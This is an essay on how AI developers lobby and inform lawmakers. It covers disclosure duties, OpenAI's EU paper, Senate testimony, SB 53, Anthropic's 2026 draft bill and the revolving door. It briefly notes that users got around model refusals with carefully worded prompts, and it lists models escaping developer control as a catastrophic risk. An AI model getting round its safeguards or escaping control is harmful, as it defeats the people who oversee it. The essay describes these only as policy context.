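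Real companies disclose more than the model predicts. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, perhaps to build a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits. Lawmakers can also infer more from silence when developers usually have evidence. If developers had evidence 90% of the time, the threshold for hiding it would rise to 0.76. Knowing which tests developers routinely run would therefore help lawmakers, even before they see any results.

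### What tobacco companies and Exxon knew

In 1963 the general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, testified to a House subcommittee that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Many more internal documents came out in the following years, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the major companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for decades. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state legislature relied on when it passed SB 53, cites a history of the industry's tactics.

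The oil company Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999, had its own climate scientists. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected every known projection of global temperature that these scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, and compared each with the warming that followed. There were 16 projections in 12 documents, and between 63% and 83% of them proved accurate, depending on the counting method. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as in independent studies.

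But in public, the company's leaders emphasised the uncertainty of climate science. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough "to make reasonable predictions". In a 2001 press release, the company called the error bars on a well-known graph of past temperatures "huge". Its own scientists' projections had a typical uncertainty of about 21%.

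Exxon's main failure was misleading people by exaggerating the doubts about evidence it had. It did not keep the science to itself, since five of the 12 documents were published scientific papers and four of the 16 projections came from outside researchers. Two of the three researchers who analysed the documents have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, although anyone can check their figures against the temperature record.

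Congress could learn this without Exxon. The NASA scientist James Hansen presented his own projections to Congress in 1988, and Supran and colleagues report that these were, if anything, somewhat less accurate than Exxon's average. Lawmakers who want to know about an unreleased AI model may have no outside expert like Hansen to ask, so a developer's silence can do more damage than Exxon's would have.

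### OpenAI's paper to EU officials

In May 2023, after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Sam Altman toured world capitals calling for global regulation of AI. The following month, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. Perrigo had obtained documents about the company's lobbying from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

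The draft AI Act placed strict duties on "high-risk" systems, and some proposed wording would have extended them to general-purpose models. OpenAI argued against this in the paper, writing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk "by itself", though people could put it to high-risk uses. The company recommended dropping an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.

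The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 contained neither the amendment nor earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. But Google had also argued against the high-risk label in 2022, and Microsoft had co-signed an industry letter that year opposing any section on general-purpose AI, as TIME had reported, so it is hard to tell how much difference OpenAI's paper made. The Parliament also gave the most powerful models a separate, shorter list of duties, which OpenAI said it supported.

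OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its comments, that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, because a company can believe both that governments should license very powerful future models and that GPT-3 was not dangerous enough for the strictest rules. ChatGPT also came out during the eight months between the paper and Altman's testimony. Altman didn't hide his dislike of the Act, either. He told reporters in May 2023 that he had "a lot" of criticisms and that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply.

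Still, people who heard Altman call for regulation could not know which parts of the most advanced AI bill in the world his company had tried to remove. Perrigo quotes Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, objecting that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but would not accept them as a legal minimum. OpenAI could have answered him in public if it had published the paper in 2022. None of the arguments Perrigo describes looks like a trade secret or a security risk.

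A later meeting is a better example of what may have been selective disclosure. In March 2023 OpenAI told Commission officials that it could adjust a model's instructions so that the model refused to explain, for example, how to make dangerous substances. This was true, but researchers had shown that users could get around such refusals with carefully worded prompts. If nobody from OpenAI mentioned this, the officials may have left with too much confidence in the safeguard. The quoted parts of the official record don't show whether anyone did.

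Anthropic faced a similar complaint in October 2026, when the press obtained a draft bill that the company had shared privately with congressional offices (Gold 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). Its head of federal affairs replied that the draft put the company's public proposals into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

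### What companies told the Senate

Public testimony lets lawmakers ask for the evidence behind a company's position. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted about 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three that industry witnesses often raised and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it.

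Leach argues that these beliefs led senators to treat tough regulation as impractical or un-American, and that senators dropped the caveats from companies' claims. At the first hearing, Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

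If a company notices that a legislator has mistaken a hope for a fact, the duty not to mislead gives it a reason to correct the legislator. But Leach doesn't show that Blumenthal got the idea from Altman. In another of the paper's examples, the senator spoke first. Cory Booker used the image of a genie out of the bottle at the first hearing, and William Dally of Nvidia said that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle" at the third. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from an academic, Stuart Russell.

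Industry was also less dominant than the paper suggests. Leach writes that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but the paper lists 21 witnesses. Eight belonged only to the technology industry, and two more were academics whom Leach also counts as industry. Three witnesses spoke for frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft), and a fourth spoke for the chip designer Nvidia.

Leach did not compare the testimony with what companies said in private or found in their own tests, so the study is not evidence that any witness misled Congress. At the first hearing, Altman said he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", but only after another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Much of the testimony Leach quotes consists of forecasts. The duty not to lie does little to restrain them, because nobody can yet say whether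 they are false. A senator could learn more by asking which test results a forecast is based on, and whether the company has any that suggest otherwise.

### Where the law draws the line

US law punishes lies to Congress only in some settings. Witnesses who lie under oath can be charged with perjury. Another federal statute makes it a crime to knowingly give the government a materially false statement, even without an oath. For Congress, however, it covers only authorised investigations and reviews, and administrative matters such as claims for payment. A lobbyist who lies to a congressional aide about what a bill would cost may therefore commit no crime. The same lie in a comment to a federal agency would be riskier, because the statute covers agencies more broadly.

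Perjury law does not cover answers that are true but misleading. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one, but did not mention his own. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the answer was literally true, and said the lawyer should have asked a better question. Statements of belief are also hard to prosecute. The Justice Department investigated the tobacco executives' testimony but never charged them with perjury.

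California's SB 53 is stricter about catastrophic risk. It forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about such risk from their models or how they manage it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The wording doesn't limit the ban to public statements, so it appears to cover what a developer says in a private meeting with a legislator.

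The ban has several limits. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways. The ban doesn't cover misleading claims about jobs or the cost of compliance. It also exempts statements made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the penalties apply only to large developers. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the final bill, late amendments added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A $1 million penalty might not deter a company that stood to save $100 million.

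One objection in an online discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that a ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exemption should weaken that incentive, but a cautious lawyer may still advise saying less. The ban therefore needs an accompanying duty to report, or it could make silence more common.

SB 53 does require some reporting. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally. AGORA's text of the law lets officials pass reports of safety incidents to the legislature, but has no similar provision for these summaries. The office could therefore learn of an alarming test result on an unreleased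 model while a legislator writing a bill about that danger does not.

### What a developer may keep back

A duty to volunteer evidence makes sense for evidence that could change a reasonable legislator's mind about a provision under discussion, such as a result showing that a model above or below a proposed threshold is dangerous. The duty can't cover everything, because if companies reported every failed test, legislators would face the flood of material that Wagner warned about.

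Developers can fairly withhold details to protect trade secrets, but this can also keep bad news hidden even when lawmakers know that every developer has evidence. Suppose that revealing the evidence harms a developer as much as an extra 0.1 of strictness would, because rivals learn from it. The developer will then stay silent whenever the risk exceeds 0.8. If a confidential channel reduces the harm to 0.02, the developer will stay silent only when the risk exceeds 0.96. A legislature that wants more candour should therefore offer developers such a channel.

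Some security findings should not be public, but a company can usually tell an official that a safeguard fails, and how often, without explaining how to defeat it. SB 53 has a sensible rule that lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A company could do the same when it briefs a legislator, who would then at least know that something was missing.

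Honest uncertainty doesn't excuse silence, because a company can report a result along with its doubts. A company can also be wrong without having deceived anyone. Exxon's record suggests that we can tell honest doubt from convenient doubt by comparing the uncertainty a company's scientists reported internally with the uncertainty its executives described in public.

Companies should be free to change their minds. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023 and for relief from state laws in 2025, and its views could have changed for good reasons as well as commercial ones. A company that changes its position should tell the officials who heard the earlier one and explain why. Those officials can then examine any new evidence that persuaded the company, or decide how much weight to give its concern if the old proposal became too expensive.

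## When a company drafts the bill

When a company sends a legislator a draft bill instead of a briefing, it has already chosen the words of the law, and she has to notice anything she would have written differently. Unions, charities and professional bodies also write bills for lawmakers, and US law allows it. Anthropic wrote one in 2026, and when the press published the text that October, some of the angriest critics were people who usually want the same laws as the company.

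### Why lawmakers ask for text

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), political scientist Richard Hall and economist Alan Deardorff explain this as a way to help allies rather than to buy votes or change minds. Friendly legislators care about more issues than they have the staff to pursue, so lobbyists give them free research, political intelligence and drafting, which Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy.

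Suppose a senator's office has 100 hours to spend on two bills, one about AI and one about rural clinics, and each page takes ten hours to write. If the senator divides the time equally, she gets five pages of each. A developer then supplies draft clauses that halve the work on the AI bill. She can now finish ten pages on AI in the same 50 hours, or stop at five and spend the other 25 hours on clinics. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, because she gets nothing from it unless she puts in some hours of her own. The developer has made one of her goals less work to pursue than the other, without changing her mind about either.

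Members of Congress can already get free help with legal language from nonpartisan lawyers in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel. But someone has to tell those lawyers which models the bill should cover, what a test can detect and how fast a company can report an incident, and a developer is well placed to do that.

Lobbying may be less harmless than the theory makes it look, even when it helps a legislator pursue her own aims. A senator and a developer can both want a law against catastrophic AI risks and still disagree about how much proof the government should need before it blocks a model. If she takes the developer's draft because they share the aim, she also takes its standard of proof, and she may not have realized there was a choice to make.

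### What the small print decides

Neely (2026) argues in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that the most important drafting in a statute is in the definitions, the burden of proof and the rules about who may go to court, and rarely in the headline clause.

The burden of proof is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose that keeping a model off the market for a month would cost its developer and users $200 million, and that the disaster officials fear would cost $20 billion. If p is the chance of the disaster, blocking the model is worthwhile whenever

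p × $20 billion > $200 million,

which means whenever p is above 1%. Now suppose the bill makes officials prove that the disaster is more likely than not. They can't act until p passes 50%. At a 20% chance, they would have to leave the model on sale, although the expected loss from doing so is $4 billion, twenty times the cost of blocking it. Both versions of the bill could carry the same title and the same promise to stop dangerous models.

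A low burden of proof has drawbacks too. An official who wanted to punish a company could easily claim that the chance was 2%, and a court would struggle to show otherwise. The right burden depends on which mistake is worse and how much people trust the officials, and a developer and a legislator could reasonably disagree.

The word "imminent" can matter just as much. A model that would help an amateur make a biological weapon is dangerous from the day it is released, but a judge might not call the danger imminent until someone had started to use it for that. By then a block might come too late, especially if the developer had let people download the model.

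### Model bills and the Citigroup case

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), founded in 1973, brings together state legislators, companies and conservative groups to write model bills that legislators can introduce in their own states. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that lawmakers relied on ALEC's text more when they lacked the time and resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathised with business. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory, but it also suggests that the lawmakers who accept the most text are the least able to check it.

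Legislators also copy for reasons other than ALEC. In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2019), Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray compared the wording of policies as they spread from state to state, and found more copying in legislatures with fewer resources. A 2019 investigation by *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare bills across the country. It found more than 10,000 bills over eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from model legislation, of which more than 2,100 became law.

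Copying isn't wrong in itself. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers, has drafted model acts in the open for more than a century, and much of American commercial law comes from them. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act borrowed from California's SB 53, which anyone could read. ALEC's critics worried that the public often couldn't tell where a bill had come from. ALEC kept its model bills private until 2011, when a watchdog group published more than 800 that had been leaked.

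The best-documented case of a single company drafting text for a bill in Congress is Citigroup's work on a banking bill. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed a rule that would have made banks move some of their trading in swaps out of the units that hold federally insured deposits. (A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or a commodity price.) In 2013 a House committee approved a bill that let banks keep most of this trading where it was. Eric Lipton and Ben Protess of the *New York Times*, drawing on emails they had seen, reported in *Banks' Lobbyists Help in Drafting Financial Bills* that more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected Citigroup's recommendations. Two crucial paragraphs were nearly word for word what Citigroup had prepared with other banks, except that the committee had made two words plural.

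The House passed the bill that October, but the Senate did not take it up. In December 2014 Congress put much the same language into a large spending bill that it had to pass to keep the government open, and that bill became law.

Most accusations of capture lack proof that industry acted, but the emails provide it. Whether the public lost is harder to establish. Critics said that taxpayers would again back risky trades, but Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had warned in 2010 that moving these trades out of insured banks would weaken financial stability. The line count proves that Citigroup wrote most of the bill, though a better-staffed committee might still have wanted a similar one. That committee and the members who voted on the bill would at least have known whose argument they were adopting.

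### The Anthropic draft of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic published proposals called the Advanced AI Framework. They would let the government block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and set fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research. Anthropic also said state AI laws should stand unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the framework, Quartz (2026) reported.

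According to Anthropic, some congressional offices then asked to see the framework as legislation. The company's staff wrote a draft and shared it with "a small number of congressional offices", as its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, put it. Neither he nor the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named them. The public first saw the text on 16 October, when *Politico* published it. Anthropic said in a statement that "this bill represents the proposals" in its framework (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026).

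Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with the department, examine developers' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

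Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a dangerous model | Commerce asks a court for an order | Commerce issues its own order, for up to 45 days provisionally or 90 finally |
| Outside evaluators | Register and certify themselves | Need a federal licence |
| Power to write standards later | None for evaluators or for what counts as safe | Commerce writes rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks |
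| State duties overridden | Public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting |
| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Overridden | Not expressly overridden |

Hashim (2026) made the most detailed criticism in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writing that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. A court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The draft also required the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. In the earlier calculation, the judge would have to count the $200 million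 but not the $4 billion.

This objection is strong but incomplete. The court would reach that step only after finding an imminent risk of mass casualties or huge losses, so it would already have the danger in mind. But a developer's lawyers could still quote the statute on the drawbacks of blocking, and the government's lawyers would have no matching sentence to cite on the drawbacks of waiting, though one would have been easy to add.

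Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is under existing law to get a court order against a model, because it stopped state legislatures and state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. He said the text made him "viscerally angry".

The rules on evaluators drew a different complaint. The draft did not require auditors to be licensed, so Charlie Bullock repeated his warning that they would compete to cause the least trouble. Commerce could not fix the problem later, because the draft gave it no power to set standards for auditors. Nat Purser, who had praised the FRONTIER Act, said that a law overriding state rules should at least set up a federal system "that can evolve in time". This objection applies especially to Anthropic, which often says that AI is advancing too fast for existing rules.

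Hashim credited the company's draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security, models that escape containment, and the risks of using AI to automate AI research. The two bills are also closer on one point than the criticism suggests. The FRONTIER Act, too, would make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The main difference is whether the model stays on the market while people argue about restricting it.

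Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, thought the model had to come off the market first. He argued that mistakes with frontier models may be impossible to undo, and that the government's only source of information inside the company might be an evaluator the developer picked. He accepted that officials could abuse a blocking power, but concluded that Anthropic was putting its business interests first. Hashim thought the draft was the work of a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch". That June's export-control order against Fable 5 had given the company a recent reason to want a judge involved.

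### What Anthropic said in reply

Cimino answered within days, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. He also said the company wanted any preemption of state law to be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and would rewrite the preemption clause to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

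Cimino compared the proposed court procedure for blocking a model with the emergency powers in workplace safety law. Mowshowitz replied that, under that law, officials can get a temporary order before the employer has heard about the case. The comparison therefore supports Anthropic only if Commerce could get an order just as fast. Cimino accepted that the bar should not be so high that officials never used the power. He also said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. This is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's account, in which no other agency could suspend a model, unless the draft distinguished between suspending a model and restricting who could use it. The June order formally restricted who could use a model, but in practice it suspended the model.

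Cimino defended the figure of 50 people by saying it came directly from California law, though he agreed it was probably time to reconsider it. But California's reasons for choosing that number don't automatically apply to Anthropic's draft, which uses it for a different purpose. SB 53 uses it to decide which risks a developer must assess and report, so a danger below the threshold means less paperwork. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have no power to ask for a block if the danger fell below the threshold, even if the model was likely to kill 40 people.

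Amodei gave a fuller account in a post in early December. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reproduces it in translation. When the congressional offices asked for text, he told his team to go ahead because he wanted to show that the company meant what it had said in public. He did not see the result as a complete bill, or even as an opening position in a negotiation. He took responsibility for the team packaging its language in a way that looked like a finished bill, and for the text being too broad on preemption. He had not read it himself. If the company had been seriously trying to pass a bill, he wrote, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks talking to members in Washington and probably presented the text in public.

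His explanation is plausible, and admitting the error on preemption did him some harm. But the offices that received the text could not have known how little attention he had given it. It looked like a bill, Anthropic called it one in October, and a busy aide could have pasted a clause into another bill that same week. A company's executives should read a draft law before they send it, even if they regard it as a minor project, because the recipients may take it more seriously.

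Amodei also insisted that Anthropic had asked for the same things in private as in its published frameworks. But by his own account, at least one clause overrode more state law than the framework was meant to, which made it a different request, however it came about. The June framework, as The Next Web reported it, also referred to a "significant" risk of catastrophe, while the draft required an imminent one. Few people could have noticed these differences before the leak, because few had both documents.

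He offered a better argument for using the courts. An agency with unlimited power to block models doesn't have to follow a disciplined process, he wrote, and may approve them too easily. One that has to justify itself to a judge may become more rigorous, so a rule that sounds lenient can turn out to be strict. This could well be true, and experience of releasing models might help a company judge whether it is. But the argument supports making officials explain their decisions, which they could do after blocking a model as well as before. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic was not free of bias, and asked critics not to dismiss its views automatically for that reason.

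By then Amodei had changed his method. On 30 November he had published five proposals for federal law on his own website. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) notes that they were received coolly outside the company. In the December post he said that federal rules should mainly set minimum standards that states could exceed. He wasn't sure that Anthropic would write legislative text again, and thought an informal framework that members of Congress could adapt might work better. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported that he also planned to take part personally in lobbying over the following months.

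### Amending someone else's bill

Companies more often propose changes to a bill that a legislator has already published. The legislator can then compare their text with her own, and anyone else can see what changed. The clearest AI example is SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that by July the dispute had become so bitter that the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, likened it to the gang feud in *West Side Story*.

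That month Anthropic wrote to the legislature that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state office for frontier models and to let the state penalise a developer for poor safety practices only if a catastrophe followed. In August Wiener removed the office and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, but kept a power to ask a court to stop dangerous activity. Maxwell Zeff of *TechCrunch* reported that the changes weakened the bill on Anthropic's advice. Wiener called the amendments "very reasonable" and said they did not include everything the company had requested. Anthropic then sent its cautiously favourable letter to Newsom.

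Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill. Meta argued that it would discourage companies from releasing models openly, because they would be held responsible for how other people used them. OpenAI wrote that Congress, not California, should handle the risks, and that the bill might drive engineers out of the state. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise a single provision. A legislator can do little about such an objection except withdraw the bill, whereas Anthropic had proposed wording that Wiener could accept, reject or negotiate.

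In his December account of what happened in private, Amodei wrote that he had read the bill repeatedly over several weeks, drafted several alternative structures, discussed them with Wiener's team and written most of the letter that proposed the amendments. He had also tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, and thought he had nearly succeeded. In his view, the bill would almost certainly have failed without at least one large developer willing to be neutral. Some safety advocates accused Anthropic of watering the bill down, while an investor threatened the company for not opposing it outright.

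The public letters support much of this account, but we have only Amodei's word that the original bill had no chance. A company that says a strong bill can't pass may be right, but it may also be helping to make that true by opposing the bill. Anthropic was then a small developer and did not have a veto, though OpenAI, Google and Meta together came closer to having one. Amodei says the sponsor of SB 53 also made compromises in 2025 so that at least one large company besides Anthropic would stay neutral. Moriarty and Hussain, who think companies should advise and not decide, would object to this kind of bargaining more than to any draft.

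Later exchanges were less secretive. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In its public endorsement, Anthropic warned that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations might miss some powerful models, and said developers should have to give more detail about their tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic backed a safety bill in Massachusetts in 2026, while OpenAI objected. OpenAI wrote to lawmakers suggesting a requirement like the one in Illinois. Whatever OpenAI's motive, lawmakers who get such a suggestion can read the Illinois law and ask people there how it was negotiated.

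### A test for company drafting

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any text that a company gives to a lawmaker.

1. Did the lawmaker request it? If so, the text is more likely to serve a goal that she already had.
2. Does the text name its author? Readers can allow for a company's interest only if they know about it.
3. Can the public read it? Opponents and neutral experts can then find the clauses that she missed.
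4. Does it offer alternatives? Two versions of a burden of proof, with the effects of each, show her that there is a choice to make.
5. Could her staff rewrite it? If they don't understand a clause well enough to change it, the company has in effect made the decision for her.

The third question matters most, because publication lets other people make up for failures on the others. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI law on 2 June 2026, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Sixteen days later, Khan (2026) had reviewed it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Obernolte and Trahan released their own draft that week, and Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* immediately singled out its three-year bar on state laws. The two had narrowed that bar by July. Anthropic's text got such scrutiny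 only after the leak, and the company agreed within days to rewrite one of its main clauses.

The first question, whether a lawmaker's office asked for the draft, matters least on its own. Outsiders usually can't verify this, and a lawmaker who asks for a draft hasn't agreed to everything in it. A request also isn't a reason to keep the text secret.

| Text | Requested? | Author named? | Public? | Alternatives? | Could staff rewrite it? |
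|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALEC's model bills | Legislators choose them | Rarely | Not until the 2011 leak | No | Least likely where legislators copy most |
| Citigroup's swaps text (2013) | Unclear | Not to the public | No | None known | Yes, but they changed little |
| Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 (2024) | Discussed with the sponsor | Yes | Yes | Several, by Amodei's account | Yes, and they did |
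| OpenAI's blueprint (2026) | No | Yes | Yes | None known | Yes |
| Anthropic's federal draft (2026) | Yes, by its account | Only to recipients | No | None known | Probably, with outside help |

Anthropic's federal draft does better than Citigroup's text, mainly because the company had published the ideas behind it and no committee adopted its wording. It does much worse than Anthropic's work on SB 1047. The company could have met the second and third tests by posting the draft on the day it sent it. Congressional offices sometimes want to explore an idea without attracting attention, and a company can respect that by leaving out their names. A proposed statute is meant to become public law, so it is unlikely to contain trade secrets.

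The test applies equally to groups that want stricter rules. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a complete model bill under its own name, so Mowshowitz could examine it immediately in *RTFB*. By contrast, Amodei disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had written an early draft that became one of the sources for SB 53. He described the draft as stronger than the law California passed. If he is right, publishing it in 2025 would have let Californians see which protections their legislators had given up and ask which companies had wanted them removed.

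## The revolving door between government and developers

The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts oversee. Besides sending draft laws to officials, companies sometimes hire officials who have drafted policy. In June 2026 OpenAI recruited Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team, as Dina reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (2026).

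When someone leaves a developer for government, critics worry that they still own shares in the company, hope to return to it, or see the issues as their old colleagues do. Sharing that outlook is one way cultural capture can begin. When an official leaves for a developer, critics worry that the official favoured the company while in office or will now sell it access to former colleagues.

Some people work in government temporarily while an outside body employs or pays them. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, state governments and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies, but companies may not. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, joined the government under this law. In the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, he said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior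 White House staff. He also said President Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

Companies can still pay for such placements indirectly. In 2023 *Politico* reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund six AI fellows whom a scientific association placed in Senate offices. A senator who is short of staff gets a free expert, much as she might get free drafting from a lobbyist. The association chooses the fellows, so no single company picks who advises her, but the companies can stop paying if they dislike the results.

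### Why an official might be lenient or strict

An official who hopes to work for a company could go easy on it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) calls this the "rent-seeking" hypothesis. Under the rival "human capital" hypothesis, companies want people who understand the rules, so an ambitious official will master them and enforce them aggressively to demonstrate that skill. Which hypothesis is right depends largely on whether employers are paying for knowledge or for influence.

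Comparing officials who leave with officials who stay can't settle whether those who leave favour their future employers. Suppose ten companies commit similar violations. An official fines nine of them $10 million each, but fines the tenth, which she hopes to join, only $2 million. Her colleagues fine every company $8 million for similar conduct. Her average fine is $9.2 million, so she looks stricter than her colleagues even though she greatly favoured her future employer.

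To detect whether an official favours companies that might hire her, researchers need to know how she treated different companies and which of them later hired her. They also need cases she didn't choose, since she might otherwise pick the easy ones. They need to know which cases she dropped as well, because the biggest favour she can do a company may be not to investigate it at all.

### Patent examiners and SEC lawyers

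Most of this evidence comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. According to the law firm Boult, the data cover over 10,000 examiners, about 1,000 of whom left for law firms. The office sends each application to a specialist unit, which allocates it to an examiner more or less at random. Supervisors mostly approve what examiners decide.

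Patent examiners granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. To check whether examiners simply joined firms whose work they already admired, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that an examiner might have wanted to join but didn't. Grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer. Examiners who left also favoured firms near their old university, whose location helps predict where people look for work, but examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

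The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often when the examiner went on to join the firm. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but together these results are hard to explain unless examiners were somewhat lenient towards likely employers.

The revolving door can influence officials without a secret deal. DeChiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe needs an agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. But an official can learn what pleases future employers by watching what happened to colleagues.

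Evidence from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, suggests the opposite. deHaan and colleagues traced 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil false-accounting cases filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

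Lawyers who left for law firms won somewhat larger damages than their colleagues in cases that had any, but their records were otherwise similar. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined the median firm for such work, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile had won 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive. These firms seem to have wanted to hire lawyers who had been tough enforcers.

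There were still signs of favours. On some measures, SEC lawyers who later joined the specialist firms were more lenient if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if their new firm already employed many SEC alumni. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms, a group relevant to AI agencies that recruit from developers, were no harsher or more lenient than the rest, though this comparison had only 195 observations.

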